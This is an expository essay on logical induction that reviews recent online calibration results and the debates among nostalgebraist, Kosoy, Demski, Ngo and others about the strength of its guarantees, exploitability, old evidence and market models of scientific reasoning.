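Much of the recent work is about how fast calibration can improve. A common measure of calibration error finds the total bias over the rounds with each forecast value, then adds up the sizes of these totals. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), researchers knew for years only that some sequences force this error to grow at least as fast as $T^{0.5}$ over $T$ rounds. They later raised the exponent in this lower bound to 0.528 and then to 0.54389.

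With many possible outcomes, the limits are more severe. According to *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025), a forecaster choosing among d outcomes can need roughly $d^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds to guarantee a calibration error of ε. As with the clusters, knowing the true probabilities doesn't guarantee a good record, since this limit holds even if someone tells the forecaster those probabilities each day before it makes its prediction.

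Researchers have also moved toward the kind of test that logical induction uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a forecaster as calibrated when no test in a given class can distinguish the real world from the one the forecaster hypothesises. Pseudorandomness relative to a market has the same form, where the tests are efficient weightings that can depend on the market's prices. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows how to build a deterministic predictor that passes any given finite family of tests, which may depend on both the case and the forecast. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that extend defensive forecasting to some infinite classes of tests.

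Unlike LIA, these algorithms are practical to run, and they often come with a bound on the error after a given number of rounds. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives several simple, near-optimal algorithms of this kind for calibration and for removing bias.

Online methods can also handle delayed results. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to turn any learner whose average regret vanishes despite delays into a forecaster that is calibrated across many groups of cases at once, despite the same delays. This is unlikely to help with the clusters, because their delays grow as fast as the sequence itself, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that average regret cannot be made to vanish in that case.

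## The view that the guarantees are too weak to explain learning

The theorems about logical inductors promise only that the reasoner will learn each pattern eventually, with no bound on its errors before then. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that this is too little to explain how anything learns. He accepts the proofs, and his complaint isn't that LIA is slow. He objects to the definition of exploitation, which is so permissive that an algorithm can meet the criterion and still be useless for as long as anyone will ever run it. (Tarn Fletcher posted the link to the essay on the forum where people debated it, so some early replies treat Fletcher as the author. nostalgebraist, who gives his name there as Rob, then confirmed that he had written it.)

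*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the same market construction to forecasting a sequence of observations, with "gamblers" in place of traders. Kosoy also gave the fullest replies to nostalgebraist, and by the end of their exchange they agreed on a good deal.

### A guarantee without a deadline

The theorems in the 2016 paper are *pointwise*, meaning each pattern k has its own day $N_k$ by which the reasoner has learned it to within a given margin. A *uniform* guarantee would provide one day that works for every pattern. nostalgebraist traces the weaker form to the definition of exploitation, which separates traders who can make unlimited money from those who can't but doesn't measure how quickly the market stops a trader from winning. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the reasoner has learned even one pattern by any given day, however late.

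Kosoy replied that no learner can have a uniform guarantee. Suppose a lamp has been green every day so far. One hypothesis is that it will always be green, and another is that it will turn red on day one million. Nobody can tell which is right before then, and there is a similar pair for every later day. Bayesians have the same limitation, and they take longer to learn a hypothesis that had a low prior probability. Kosoy added that a classic theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives no rates of convergence either, and researchers have cited it hundreds of times. The theorem is about how Bayesians with different priors come to agree as they see the same data.

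Another participant made a similar argument about traders. Requiring that, after some day, no trader can multiply its money by more than a factor of 1+ε would be too strong, because traders can have facts written into their programs. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true and the reasoner can't yet tell them apart, so it prices each at a tenth of a cent. A trader with the right answer built in multiplies its money by 1,000, and new groups of sentences like this keep appearing forever.

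The same participant thought that a pointwise guarantee is stronger than it sounds, because one efficient trader can look for incoherent prices in a steadily growing set of sentences while also testing many statistical patterns and searching for proofs in several ways. Once the market stops losing money to that trader, it is doing reasonably well on all of these at once.

nostalgebraist counted the difficulty of getting uniform results against the framework. Traders and exploitation were new ideas in the 2016 paper, so if they put the most obvious improvement out of reach, they may be the wrong ideas for the problem. This doesn't work against Kosoy's lamp argument, which applies to every framework. But he could drop the demand for uniformity and still have a complaint. A Bayesian's learning time depends on the prior probability of the hypothesis in a way that mathematicians can write down,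 and the logical induction criterion has nothing that corresponds to this.

A learning theory can give rates without setting a common deadline for all hypotheses. *When is inductive inference possible* (2024) proves that a learner can succeed on every hypothesis in a class exactly when the class is a countable union of online learnable classes. Its framework is non-uniform, but every class that meets this condition also has a bound on regret at each time step. For any other class, the regret may shrink arbitrarily slowly.

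### Newton's method and a list of fractions

Kosoy said that a logical inductor is meant to prove that certain properties can hold together, not to be practical, and that such proofs have often come before useful algorithms. In statistical learning theory, choosing the model that best fits the data provably works if the class of models isn't too rich. For neural networks this choice is computationally intractable, so people use gradient descent instead, which works, though nobody knows quite why. She expects that there are also efficient algorithms similar to logical induction that work on some large and natural class of problems.

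nostalgebraist agreed that asymptotic results sometimes lead to practical algorithms, but he thought that convergence alone is a poor reason to expect it. He compared two ways of finding a root of a function. One is Newton's method, which uses the slope of the function to improve each guess. The other is to list all the fractions in an arbitrary order and try them one by one. Both converge, since some fraction is as close to the root as you like.

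The difference is easy to see with the square root of 2. If Newton's method starts at 1, its fourth step gives 665857/470832, which is correct to 11 decimal places. If you instead try the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of their denominators, you go through about 67 billion before you find one this close. In a worse order, the search could take arbitrarily long.

nostalgebraist thinks LIA is too much like the list. It brings in the traders one day at a time, in an order that nobody has chosen for its usefulness, so on any given day all but finitely many of them have had no influence on the prices.

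To sharpen this argument, he imagined a version of LIA that stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, the tower of 3s from the Benford test. The proofs of the theorems don't apply to this version, because they need every efficiently computable trader. But its prices are exactly the same as LIA's until day 3↑↑↑3, so the change makes the method of combining traders no more or less useful.

Kosoy answered that the shortened version still can't be exploited by any of the traders it includes. Provability induction, for example, needs only one trader for each sequence of theorems and each margin of error. If that trader is on the shortened list, the theorems' prices come within that margin of 1. nostalgebraist replied that you would keep only finitely many of the infinitely many properties, and would have to work out which ones.

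She also argued that the late start isn't essential, because the gamblers in her own paper make bets of limited size and she could have included all of them from the first day. As for the comparison with Newton's method, the existence of a market that can resist every trader is worth proving even if the result is weak, because it isn't trivial like the existence of a fraction close to the root. She also finds the list of fractions more contrived than the market construction, though she called this a subjective judgment.

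She is right that the existence proof is a real result, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection. The hard part of the proof is finding prices that balance many traders at once, and the shortened version does this too. He was willing to believe that this way of combining traders might lead to something practical, but said that learning about the criterion afterwards would not have changed how hopeful he was. The participant who defended pointwise guarantees was less hopeful about the construction, because finding a fixed point every day takes a great deal of computation.

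### Which traders should come first

nostalgebraist contrasted LIA's list with *structural risk minimisation*, a method for choosing how complicated a model should be. Suppose you want to fit a polynomial to noisy data and don't know what degree to use. Higher degrees always fit the data at least as well, but they also fit the noise. The method arranges the possible models in nested classes, such as polynomials of degree up to 1, up to 2, up to 3 and so on. It then picks the class with the best combination of a close fit and a low penalty for size. The measure of size is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can separate into two groups in every possible way.

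There may be infinitely many classes here too. With unlimited data, you could go through them in any order and eventually reach the best one, but in practice the order is crucial because it lets the method find a good class from limited data.

Kosoy didn't think this order was special. A class that contains another can't have a smaller VC dimension, so any sequence of nested classes has the required order. The nth class could contain the first n hypotheses from any list, so the order could be as arbitrary as LIA's list of traders. The method works well for polynomials because we expect most functions in the real world to be fairly smooth, which is a prior belief. She would use a similar belief to order the traders, giving simple ones more weight because we expect simple patterns to matter more.

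nostalgebraist answered that the preference for small classes is part of the mathematics. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the method, splits a model's expected error into its error on the data and a term that depends on the VC dimension. When data are scarce, the second term is large, so a smaller class reduces the very quantity you are trying to minimise. Vapnik's theorem on the rate of convergence also depends on how the size of the chosen class grows with the amount of data.

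Each view is right about a different part of the method. The mathematics shows that a large class is risky when data are scarce, because some of its models will fit by luck. But it doesn't determine which functions to put in the small classes, and if all the good ones are in large classes, the method learns slowly.

Kosoy suggested ranking traders by simplicity, giving each one a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. (The programs need a time limit, or nobody could compute the prices.) A program's length depends on the programming language, which makes only a limited difference for Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but Kosoy didn't know whether two languages would give similar logical inductors. nostalgebraist thought that results about a good ordering of this kind, rather than the criterion, would determine whether methods like LIA work well in practice.

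### Whether a plain search would do as well

A commenter in another discussion asked what logical induction adds to what an ordinary AI developer might try. The developer would search through reasonably fast programs for a simple one that has assigned accurate probabilities to sentences in the past, then use it for new sentences. If a trader could exploit this program, the trader's strategy would show where the program's probabilities are wrong. A program that corrected those errors would predict better, and a powerful enough search would find it.

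This is close to how LIA works, but correcting the prices in response to one trader may give another trader an opportunity to profit. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor shows that a market can deal with all the traders together, and it isn't obvious that repeated corrections would achieve this.

A plain search also has two problems that came up earlier. It can score programs only on settled sentences, so its scoring doesn't favour programs that assign coherent probabilities to undecidable ones. It also favours programs with good records, but those programs may only have been lucky, like the gambler who always bet on heads.

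The search could be modified to deal with both problems, for instance by requiring coherence and by counting each coin only once. LIA doesn't need these repairs, but this is an advantage only in the long run. Nothing in the theory shows that LIA would give better probabilities than a well-designed search on any particular day.

### Replacing the first 10^100 days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result that directly supports nostalgebraist's view of the criterion. A logical inductor remains one even if you change its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, as in the earlier example of day 23.

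To see why, suppose you change the prices on the first N days and some trader can exploit the altered market. You can then build a second trader with the altered prices written into its program. It does nothing for the first N days, then makes the trades the first trader would make after seeing the altered prices. On the original market, its net worth differs from the first trader's only by what the first trader gained or lost from its trades on the first N days. That difference is bounded, so the second trader exploits the original market, which is impossible if the original was a logical inductor.

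A market could therefore price "1+1=2" and everything else at 0 for 10^100 days, then switch to LIA's prices, and it would satisfy the criterion. Compare this with LIA and with nostalgebraist's shortened version:

| Algorithm | Prices in the first 10^100 days | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| LIA | LIA's prices | Yes |
| LIA with its first 10^100 days replaced | 0 for every sentence | Yes |
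| LIA with no traders after number 3↑↑↑3 | LIA's prices | The proof no longer applies |

If you had to use one of the last two algorithms, you would choose the one without the guarantee. Meeting the criterion is therefore not enough to make an algorithm reason well within a human lifetime, and an algorithm can do so without meeting it.

Kosoy conceded that the criterion is too weak by itself. She sees it as a first step and expects the actual construction to have stronger properties than the criterion requires. Bayesian inference likewise does much more than the theorem about merging opinions guarantees.

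### No program can compute the waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues say little about speed. LIA has no definite running time, because this depends on the order in which it lists the traders and the order in which the market maker tries rational prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to settle, but they leave the details as an open problem.

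Every logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computer programs has one proven limit. If a function f gives a deadline for each theorem φ, so that the price of φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε), then no program can compute f.

If a program could compute the deadline, it could also decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem. It would run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other, through smaller and smaller values of ε, for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds for some small ε. One of the searches would always end and give the right answer, but Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for arithmetic.

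A commenter named Alex thought this put logical induction in a worse position than most asymptotic theories. He imagined someone with a slow algorithm, for a problem known to have no fast one, arguing that the algorithm will probably be fast in practice. He thought nobody would take this argument seriously and that logical induction was in a similar position, except that its waiting time is uncomputable rather than merely long. Even if each day's prices were quick to compute, you could never know that you had run the logical inductor for enough days.

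The theorems about day n have the same problem, even though they concern prices long before the limit. An efficient program can write out the sequence "φ, φ, φ, ...". If a program could compute the day from which provability induction holds for any given sequence and margin, it could compute that day for this sequence. It would then have computed the deadline, which no program can do.

But any rival theory would have the same problem, because the proof uses only the facts that the prices are computable, that the price of every theorem approaches 1, and that no other sentence's price does. Even for a program that sets every price to 0 and changes it to 1 when it finds a proof, there is no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to change.

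### A ceiling on what a gambler can win

Learning theorists often limit how many mistakes a learner makes, without limiting when it makes them. Kosoy gave a bound of this kind for her market construction. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k, and let ζ(c) be the weight of the version of each gambler that has a budget of c dollars. Suppose that up to some day, gambler k would never be down by b dollars or more, whatever happened next. Then even in the best case its winnings up to that day are at most

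$$\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{c}\, \xi(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{\xi(k)\,\sum_{c > b} \zeta(c)}.$$

Take the weights to be $\xi(k) = 2^{-k}$ and $\zeta(c) = 2^{-c}$, with k and c starting at 1. The top of the fraction is then 2. For gambler 10 with a loss limit of 1 dollar, the versions with larger budgets have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2, so the bound is

$$\frac{2}{2^{-10} \times \tfrac12} = 4{,}096 \text{ dollars}.$$

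The bound follows from the same accounting as LIA's ceiling. Every version of gambler 10 with a budget above 1 dollar wins the same amount W, so together they add W/2,048 to the gamblers' total. All the other versions combined lose less than 2 dollars after weighting. Kosoy's prices keep the total from being positive, so W is at most 4,096 dollars.

The formula gives a slightly higher bound than necessary, because the numerator includes possible losses by the winning versions. Leaving those out lowers the bound to 4,093 dollars. For LIA the corresponding bound is 6,144 dollars, because the market maker lets the firm gain up to 1 dollar.

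To turn this into a number of mistakes, suppose that every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it. Before each of those bits, gambler 10 buys one share in "the next bit will be a repeat" if the forecaster gives this a probability of 90% or less. It wins at least 10 cents each time, so the forecaster can make this mistake at most 40,960 times.

A gambler that reinvests its winnings gives a much better bound. Suppose gambler 10 starts with 1 dollar and buys one share for each dollar it has. It never stakes more than 90% of its money, so it stays within the loss limit, and every mistake by the forecaster increases the gambler's wealth by at least 10%. After 88 mistakes the gambler would have more than 4,390 dollars, which is over the ceiling. So the forecaster can make at most 87 mistakes of this kind.

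For such a gambler, the limit on mistakes rises by only about seven with each further place on the list. Gambler 1,000 can win at most about 4 × 10^301 dollars, but this allows only 7,287 mistakes. Kosoy compared her bound to standard guarantees in online learning, and the comparison is fair for gamblers that reinvest.

The limit on mistakes could also depend heavily on the weights. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. In a list ordered by length, a gambler with such a program may come after about 10^30 others. If the weight halves with every place on the list, as it does in LIA, the limit is around 10^31 mistakes. With Kosoy's suggested weight of $2^{-100}$, it is 741. A low limit therefore requires weights that fall slowly enough along the list, as well as a list that puts simple programs first.

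The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. With logical sentences, the trader may also have to wait a very long time between bets. In the earlier example of the slow program prg, a trader that holds one bet at a time and waits for each proof makes its third bet after day 10 billion. Meanwhile, the reasoner could misprice billions of other sentences in the sequence, and none of those mistakes would count toward the bound on this trader's winnings.

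The ceiling on a trader's winnings comes from the construction, and the criterion doesn't imply it. A market that begins by pricing every sentence at zero for 10^100 days still meets the criterion, but a trader who buys "1+1=2" for nothing on each of those days can win far more than 6,144 dollars. The participant who defended pointwise guarantees pointed out that LIA already limits how far each trader can multiply its initial wealth, although the 2016 paper doesn't state this as a result. nostalgebraist's criticism therefore applies to the criterion, but an algorithm with well-chosen weights has guarantees that the criterion doesn't provide.

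### The final prices are exploitable

In another respect the criterion looks too strong. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are coherent, and no amount of further thinking would improve them. Yet if a reasoner offered these final prices every day from the start, a trader could exploit it. (No program can compute the limiting prices, so this reasoner wouldn't count as a market anyway, but the trader's profits have a different cause.)

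A forum contributor called Diffractor showed this with a sequence of sentences α₁, α₂, α₃, … that Peano arithmetic can't decide. Every combination of true and false for these sentences is consistent with the axioms. The first m sentences have $2^m$ possible patterns of true and false, and exactly one of them is true. The prices of these patterns add up to 1 dollar, so at least one pattern costs $2^{-m}$ dollars or less.

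The trader goes through all the patterns of length 1, then all those of length 2, and so on. Each day it sells what it has and buys 1 dollar's worth of the next pattern. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than 1 dollar at risk. If all patterns of the same length have the same price, its position develops like this:

| Length of pattern | Price | Shares for 1 dollar | Net worth if the pattern is true |
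|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 2 | 1 dollar |
| 2 | 25 cents | 4 | 3 dollars |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | 8 | 7 dollars |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | 1,024 | 1,023 dollars |

The deductive process never rules out any of these patterns, so the values in the last column are all plausible, and they grow without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices by the official definition, but it never makes any money. It only holds bigger and bigger bets on less and less probable outcomes.

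This strategy fails against a real logical inductor because the inductor's prices are still moving. Either the trader loses more and more money when it resells, or it stops finding patterns that are cheap enough. The criterion therefore restricts how the prices approach their limits as well as the limits themselves.

The logical induction criterion restricts an inductor's final probabilities only loosely. For any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, and any finite list of events that each depend on finitely many bits, some inductor over such sequences has final probabilities that match the distribution on all of these events as closely as you like.

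Diffractor suggested two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's winnings only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other is to require the trader's net worth to grow toward infinity in some world, so that an occasional spike isn't enough. Another commenter sketched an argument that the second change doesn't help. A trader can look for a sequence of sentences where, for each n, the first n are all true with probability at most $2^{-n}$, and spend $2^{-n}$ dollars on their conjunction. It gets at least one share each time and spends no more than 1 dollar in total. In a world where all the sentences are true, every share pays a dollar, so the trader's wealth grows forever.

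Sam Eisenstat and a colleague later worked out a weaker criterion, under which a trader counts as exploiting the market only if it actually makes the money. Constant prices can satisfy this criterion. The work is unpublished, but the colleague described a surprising result. If a single method of setting prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one, apart from some possible technical conditions. So the two criteria differ only for prices tailored to one particular process, such as those of a reasoner that has the final answers built in from the start.

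The colleague concluded that the 2016 paper should have required a logical inductor to work with every deductive process, since a reasoner tailored to one of them may know the answers in advance instead of being able to learn them. This requirement would exclude the reasoner with built-in answers, but it wouldn't set the deadlines nostalgebraist wants, because a method that works with every deductive process can still output only zeros for its first 10^100 days.

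## The view that the market models how theories are learned

Abram Demski and the researcher Richard Ngo think a market of traders is a better picture of how people develop theories than Bayesian reasoning is, and they value logical induction for this regardless of how fast it learns. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns probabilities to all possible observations, shares a fixed total of belief with its rivals, and is under consideration from the start. Few scientific theories are like this, and Ngo argues in *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* that traders resemble them more closely than Bayesian hypotheses do.

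Ngo had dismissed logical induction because its output is a list of probabilities for sentences. His 2024 essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* objected to reasoning this way, and he preferred to assign degrees of truth to models of the world. General relativity, for instance, is strictly false because it conflicts with quantum physics, but it is very close to the truth. He later decided that logical induction does something similar, with traders as the models and their wealth as the degree of truth.

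### Theories that cover only part of the world

Steven Byrnes pointed out in a comment on Ngo's essay that the law of conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium. To use the law as a Bayesian hypothesis, you would have to combine it with guesses about tritium and everything else it leaves open. You also couldn't divide 100% of your belief between this law and, say, the theory of evolution, because both can be true. In a market, one trader can bet only on energy while another bets only on biology, and both can make money.

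Traders can also join late. Bayesians have a way to make room for new theories, which the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed. They set aside some probability, perhaps 10%, for a *catch-all* hypothesis that none of the theories so far is right, and they give part of it to each new theory. LIA has a similar reserve, since the weights of all traders still to come add up to $2^{-n}$ after day n. But a Bayesian must decide how probable each observation is if the catch-all is true, and it is hard to say what "something else" predicts. A trader that hasn't arrived yet simply makes no bets. (Philosophers also disagree about what happens when someone first thinks of a new possibility. De Canson, in *Beliefs about unobserved*, argues that it divides existing possibilities more finely.)

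Demski's main concern is what happens when none of the theories is true. In *Radical Probabilism*, he imagines a fair coin and a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time and that it does so two thirds of the time. If they start out equally likely, the probability of the second depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up:

| Heads minus tails | Probability of "two thirds heads" |
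|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

After 100 flips, a lead of 10 in either direction is common, so the Bayesian may be almost certain of a false hypothesis. The lead also returns to zero infinitely often, so the Bayesian's beliefs never settle. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges, whether or not any trader has the right theory.

The Bayesian could have included the fair coin among its hypotheses, but Demski argues that nobody can include the whole world, because any hypothesis a person can hold in mind is simpler than the world. If two ideal predictors play rock-paper-scissors, neither can contain a perfect model of the other, because the other could use the same prediction to choose a different move. Each might settle for treating the other's moves as random, but in general there may be no best imperfect hypothesis.

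Demski takes the name of his essay from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who denied that every rational change of belief must come from conditioning on an observation. A commenter pointed out that giving up a rule can't by itself guarantee convergence. The guarantee in Demski's argument comes from logical induction.

One benefit of Jeffrey's view is that you can doubt a theory before you have a better one. Under Bayes' rule, a theory loses probability only to hypotheses that predicted the data better. Demski thinks people often lose confidence in a theory just because it has surprised them too many times. A trader can likewise sell shares in a theory's predictions whenever the theory's recent record is poor, even if it has no alternative.

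### Credit for being early

Three pairs of brackets can be arranged in five ways so that every bracket closes properly, and four pairs in 14 ways. These are Catalan numbers, which Demski uses to show how the market rewards mathematical discoveries. The definition already determines every number in the sequence, so a Bayesian who knows the definition has a hypothesis that explains the data perfectly. It is hard to see, on this account, why mathematicians should want the formula

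$$C_n = \frac{(2n)!}{n!\,(n+1)!}.$$

With 20 pairs there are 6,564,120,420 arrangements. Counting them one by one would take a person centuries, but the formula gives the answer in minutes. If the deductive process has to count, a trader with the formula gets the answer sooner and can buy shares in it while they are still cheap.

How much a trader can earn depends on what market prices already reflect. According to the prime number theorem, about 7% of numbers near a million are prime. If the market prices "n is prime" at 20 cents for all such numbers, a trader that uses the theorem can sell shares and make an average of about 13 cents on each. Once the price has fallen to 7 cents, the trader can't profit from the theorem any more. Prices may later reflect that the even numbers aren't prime and that about 14% of the odd ones are. If the trader still values shares for odd numbers at 7 cents,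 its sales might push their price down to 12 cents, and it would then lose an average of about 2 cents a share.

### Mercury's perihelion

A market that pays only for early predictions gives a theory no credit for explaining facts that are already known. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its *perihelion*, moves slowly around the Sun. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that it moves about 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's theory could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In November 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists regard this as strong support for the theory, even though they had known about the difference for decades. A fact you are already certain of seems unable to change your beliefs, which philosophers call the *problem of old evidence*.

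Solomonoff induction avoids the problem. It considers every program that could have generated the observations and gives each one the weight

$$2^{-\ell} \times (\text{probability that the program gives to all observations so far}),$$

where ℓ is the program's length in bits. No computer can run the full method, but someone approximating it can calculate this weight for a new hypothesis whenever they think of it. Facts discovered before the hypothesis count as much as facts discovered afterwards.

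The length penalty prevents a theory from gaining weight just by having the observed result written into it. Suppose Newton's theory plus an unknown disturbance makes every whole number from 1 to 128 arcseconds equally likely. Adding the number 43 to the theory would make the observation 128 times as probable, but specifying one number out of 128 takes 7 bits, which cuts the theory's weight by a factor of 128, so the two effects cancel. General relativity yields 43 without this addition. If it were only 5 bits longer than Newton's theory with the disturbance, it would have four times the weight based on Mercury alone.

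Suppose that a market also covers astronomical observations, and that a trader based on general relativity joins in 1915. A share in "Mercury's unexplained motion is 43 arcseconds" already costs a dollar, so the trader can't profit by buying it. It can profit from the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measure how far the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian figure. If shares in the larger figure cost 10 cents before the measurement, the trader makes 90 cents on each.

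Ngo thinks scientists take a position between these two. They count old evidence but give much more weight to advance predictions, partly because someone may have designed a theory to fit what was already known.

Garrabrant and colleagues list the use of old evidence as a desideratum, and say it is unclear whether logical inductors satisfy it. A theory can also appear in the market as a sentence with its own price, which complicates the question. Let H be general relativity, written as a sentence, and let E be the fact about Mercury. The sentence "if H, then E" is true in every world where E is true, so if E costs a dollar, "if H, then E" costs a dollar too. A reasoner who already knows E therefore can't later learn "if H, then E" and raise the price of H in response. Einstein discovered that E can be *derived* from his equations. A logical inductor can be unsure of that and learn it later,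 but the criterion doesn't require the price of H to rise when it does.

Similarly, H's price must fall to zero if H contradicts an established fact, but it needn't fall when the reasoner notices that H only makes the fact improbable. Demski considers this an advantage because otherwise someone could lower any theory's price by choosing which of its consequences to prove first.

### Betting on a method in advance

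A theory proposed after the evidence is known may still benefit from that evidence if another trader bets on it, an idea Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. Before anyone has thought of general relativity, a trader can bet that a certain method of searching for theories will produce one that fits the known facts and then predicts new ones. If the method has worked before, the trader has money to bet on the next theory it produces. In 1915, the trader could bet on general relativity's prediction about starlight *because* the theory explains Mercury's orbit.

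A logical inductor might learn to rely on proofs in the same way. It starts with no built-in connection between a proof of a sentence and the sentence's truth. A trader can bet that the sentences the deductive process releases will turn out to have proofs, and it will keep winning. The market can then learn to rely on a newly discovered proof of a sentence before the process releases that sentence.

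The backer has to be able to check what the theory predicts. Demski imagines a "Great Master" whose pronouncements are always right but whose reasons nobody else knows. His followers can trust his next pronouncement, but they can't work out what his view implies about a fact he hasn't mentioned. To test his view against old evidence, they have to ask him, and he may already know the answer. If anyone can calculate what a theory implies, nobody can change its predictions afterwards without being noticed. Demski concludes that old evidence favours explicit theories over unexplained expertise, though he calls the argument informal.

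This would explain how a market could learn to give weight to old evidence. It doesn't determine how much credit general relativity should get for explaining Mercury's orbit, or ensure that a suitable backer is rich enough in 1915.

Ngo suggests that traders could judge late arrivals themselves if they had enough information about each other. Dealers in financial markets face a similar problem, called *adverse selection*. A buyer may know something that makes a share worth more than the dealer thought, so the dealer charges a little extra. Similarly, traders could give less weight to a newcomer's success with old facts, because the newcomer may have had those facts from the start. Ngo doesn't know how to build this into the market.

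The more direct solution would be to rerun the market from the beginning with the new trader in it. This is much harder than rescoring a Bayesian hypothesis, because the trader's bets would change past prices, which would change what every other trader won and lost.

A rerun would also reward programs that already contain the answers. If the market had priced 100 past yes-or-no questions at 50 cents each, a program with a table of the answers could double its money 100 times, turning 1 dollar into $2^{100}$ dollars. Solomonoff's length penalty would exactly cancel this gain, because the table adds 100 bits to the program. A market could have the same protection if each extra bit in a trader's program halved its starting money, much like the weights Kosoy proposed. LIA lacks this protection because its weights follow an arbitrary list.

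### Solomonoff's ideal and a noisy ruler

Byrnes prefers to keep Solomonoff induction as the ideal and explain scientific practice by people's poor judgement of simplicity. If scientists could count the bits in a theory perfectly, they would have no reason to treat old evidence differently from new. In practice, they overlook special assumptions added to make a theory fit. Byrnes proposes a model in which the true hypothesis consists of separate parts for separate subjects, and every measurement of complexity is extremely noisy. One could then judge methods such as logical induction by how closely they approximate Solomonoff induction under these conditions.

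Suppose a new theory makes the known facts about 1,000 times as probable as the old theory does, an advantage of 10 bits. If the new theory also contains 10 bits of special assumptions that nobody noticed, it deserves no credit, but it will seem to deserve a lot. If it then does equally well on facts that nobody knew when it was written, hidden assumptions can't explain its success as easily.

This gives a reason for Ngo's middle position and a rough measure of how far to trust explanations of old facts. The worse people are at judging simplicity in a field, the less they should trust such explanations there. Byrnes offered this as a first thought and hasn't worked out the mathematics.

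A commenter, Tim H, questioned whether simplicity should have this role. Statisticians often choose between models by penalising each one for its adjustable parameters. A result from 1977 shows that, with enough data, one such penalty picks the same models as *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which removes each data point in turn, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the missing point. Tim H concluded that simplicity matters only as a sign of predictive accuracy, so measuring accuracy directly would be better. On this view, an old fact is a fair test of a theory if nobody used it to fit the theory. General relativity does well by this standard because it has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get 43 arcseconds.

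Another commenter replied that several theories can predict equally well but differ on what exists, so simplicity might be needed to choose between them.

Byrnes's ideal, Solomonoff induction, also has trouble with mathematics, where logical induction started. Demski imagines a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if Peano arithmetic proves the nth sentence and 0 if Peano arithmetic refutes it. The reasoner learns each bit when a theorem prover settles that sentence, so the bits arrive out of order. Solomonoff induction then never gives any probability to hypotheses consistent with Peano arithmetic, and it predicts badly. A slightly faster copy of the theorem prover would have each answer just in time. Solomonoff induction therefore seems the wrong ideal for a theory of how mathematicians form conjectures, however well it suits physics.

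A preference for simplicity can also come from certain traders in the market. Demski describes *Occam traders*, which buy shares in sentences according to how simple the sentences are. They make money if enough of those sentences turn out to be true. They also influence the prices of sentences that will never be settled, for which there is little other evidence.

### Models and betting strategies

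A scientific theory makes predictions but doesn't tell you how to bet on them. Suppose several traders know that claims of a certain type are true 80% of the time, and the market prices them all at 50 cents. Each trader starts with 1 dollar and always stakes the same fraction of its money. Of the first 10 claims, 8 turn out to be true:

| Fraction staked each time | Money after 10 claims |
|---|---|
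| 1% | 1.06 dollars |
| 60% | 6.87 dollars |
| 95% | 52 cents |
| 100% | 0 |

These traders all have the same correct model. The 60% trader uses the Kelly strategy, which makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. The others do worse only because they bet badly, so you can't judge a trader's model by its wealth unless you also know its strategy.

A trader can also make money without a model. Ngo's example is a trader that buys "A or B" and sells A whenever "A or B" is cheaper than A, without estimating how likely A and B are. He compares such traders to human reflexes and rules of thumb, which often work without any explicit belief.

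Ngo expects the largest long-run profits to go to traders whose models contain important insights that other traders lack. He would like a proof that almost all the wealth ends up with traders who use a particular kind of strategy, such as Kelly betting. In a logical inductor, such a proof would have to be about how traders divide a limited amount of winnings, because prices eventually reflect even the best trader's knowledge.

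### Wealth and truth

Wealth is a poor measure of whether a trader's theory is true, even among traders who bet equally well, because it also depends on when they entered the market. A trader with a true theory can make a large profit if it enters when prices are badly wrong, but makes almost nothing if it enters after they have improved.

Ngo himself worries that traders compete for wealth but not for truth. If a mostly true theory were split into ten slightly different versions that shared its money equally, each would be about as true as the original but have only a tenth of its wealth. You could add up the wealth of similar theories, but you would have to decide which theories to group together, and the groups would still compete with each other.

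The market also favours contrarians. Suppose 100 claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and the market prices 99 of them at 90 cents and one at 10 cents. A conformist agrees with every price and never trades. A contrarian spots the mistake, but wrongly gives 20 of the other claims a probability of 70%. For each claim, the number of shares it buys or sells equals the gap in dollars between the price and its estimate.

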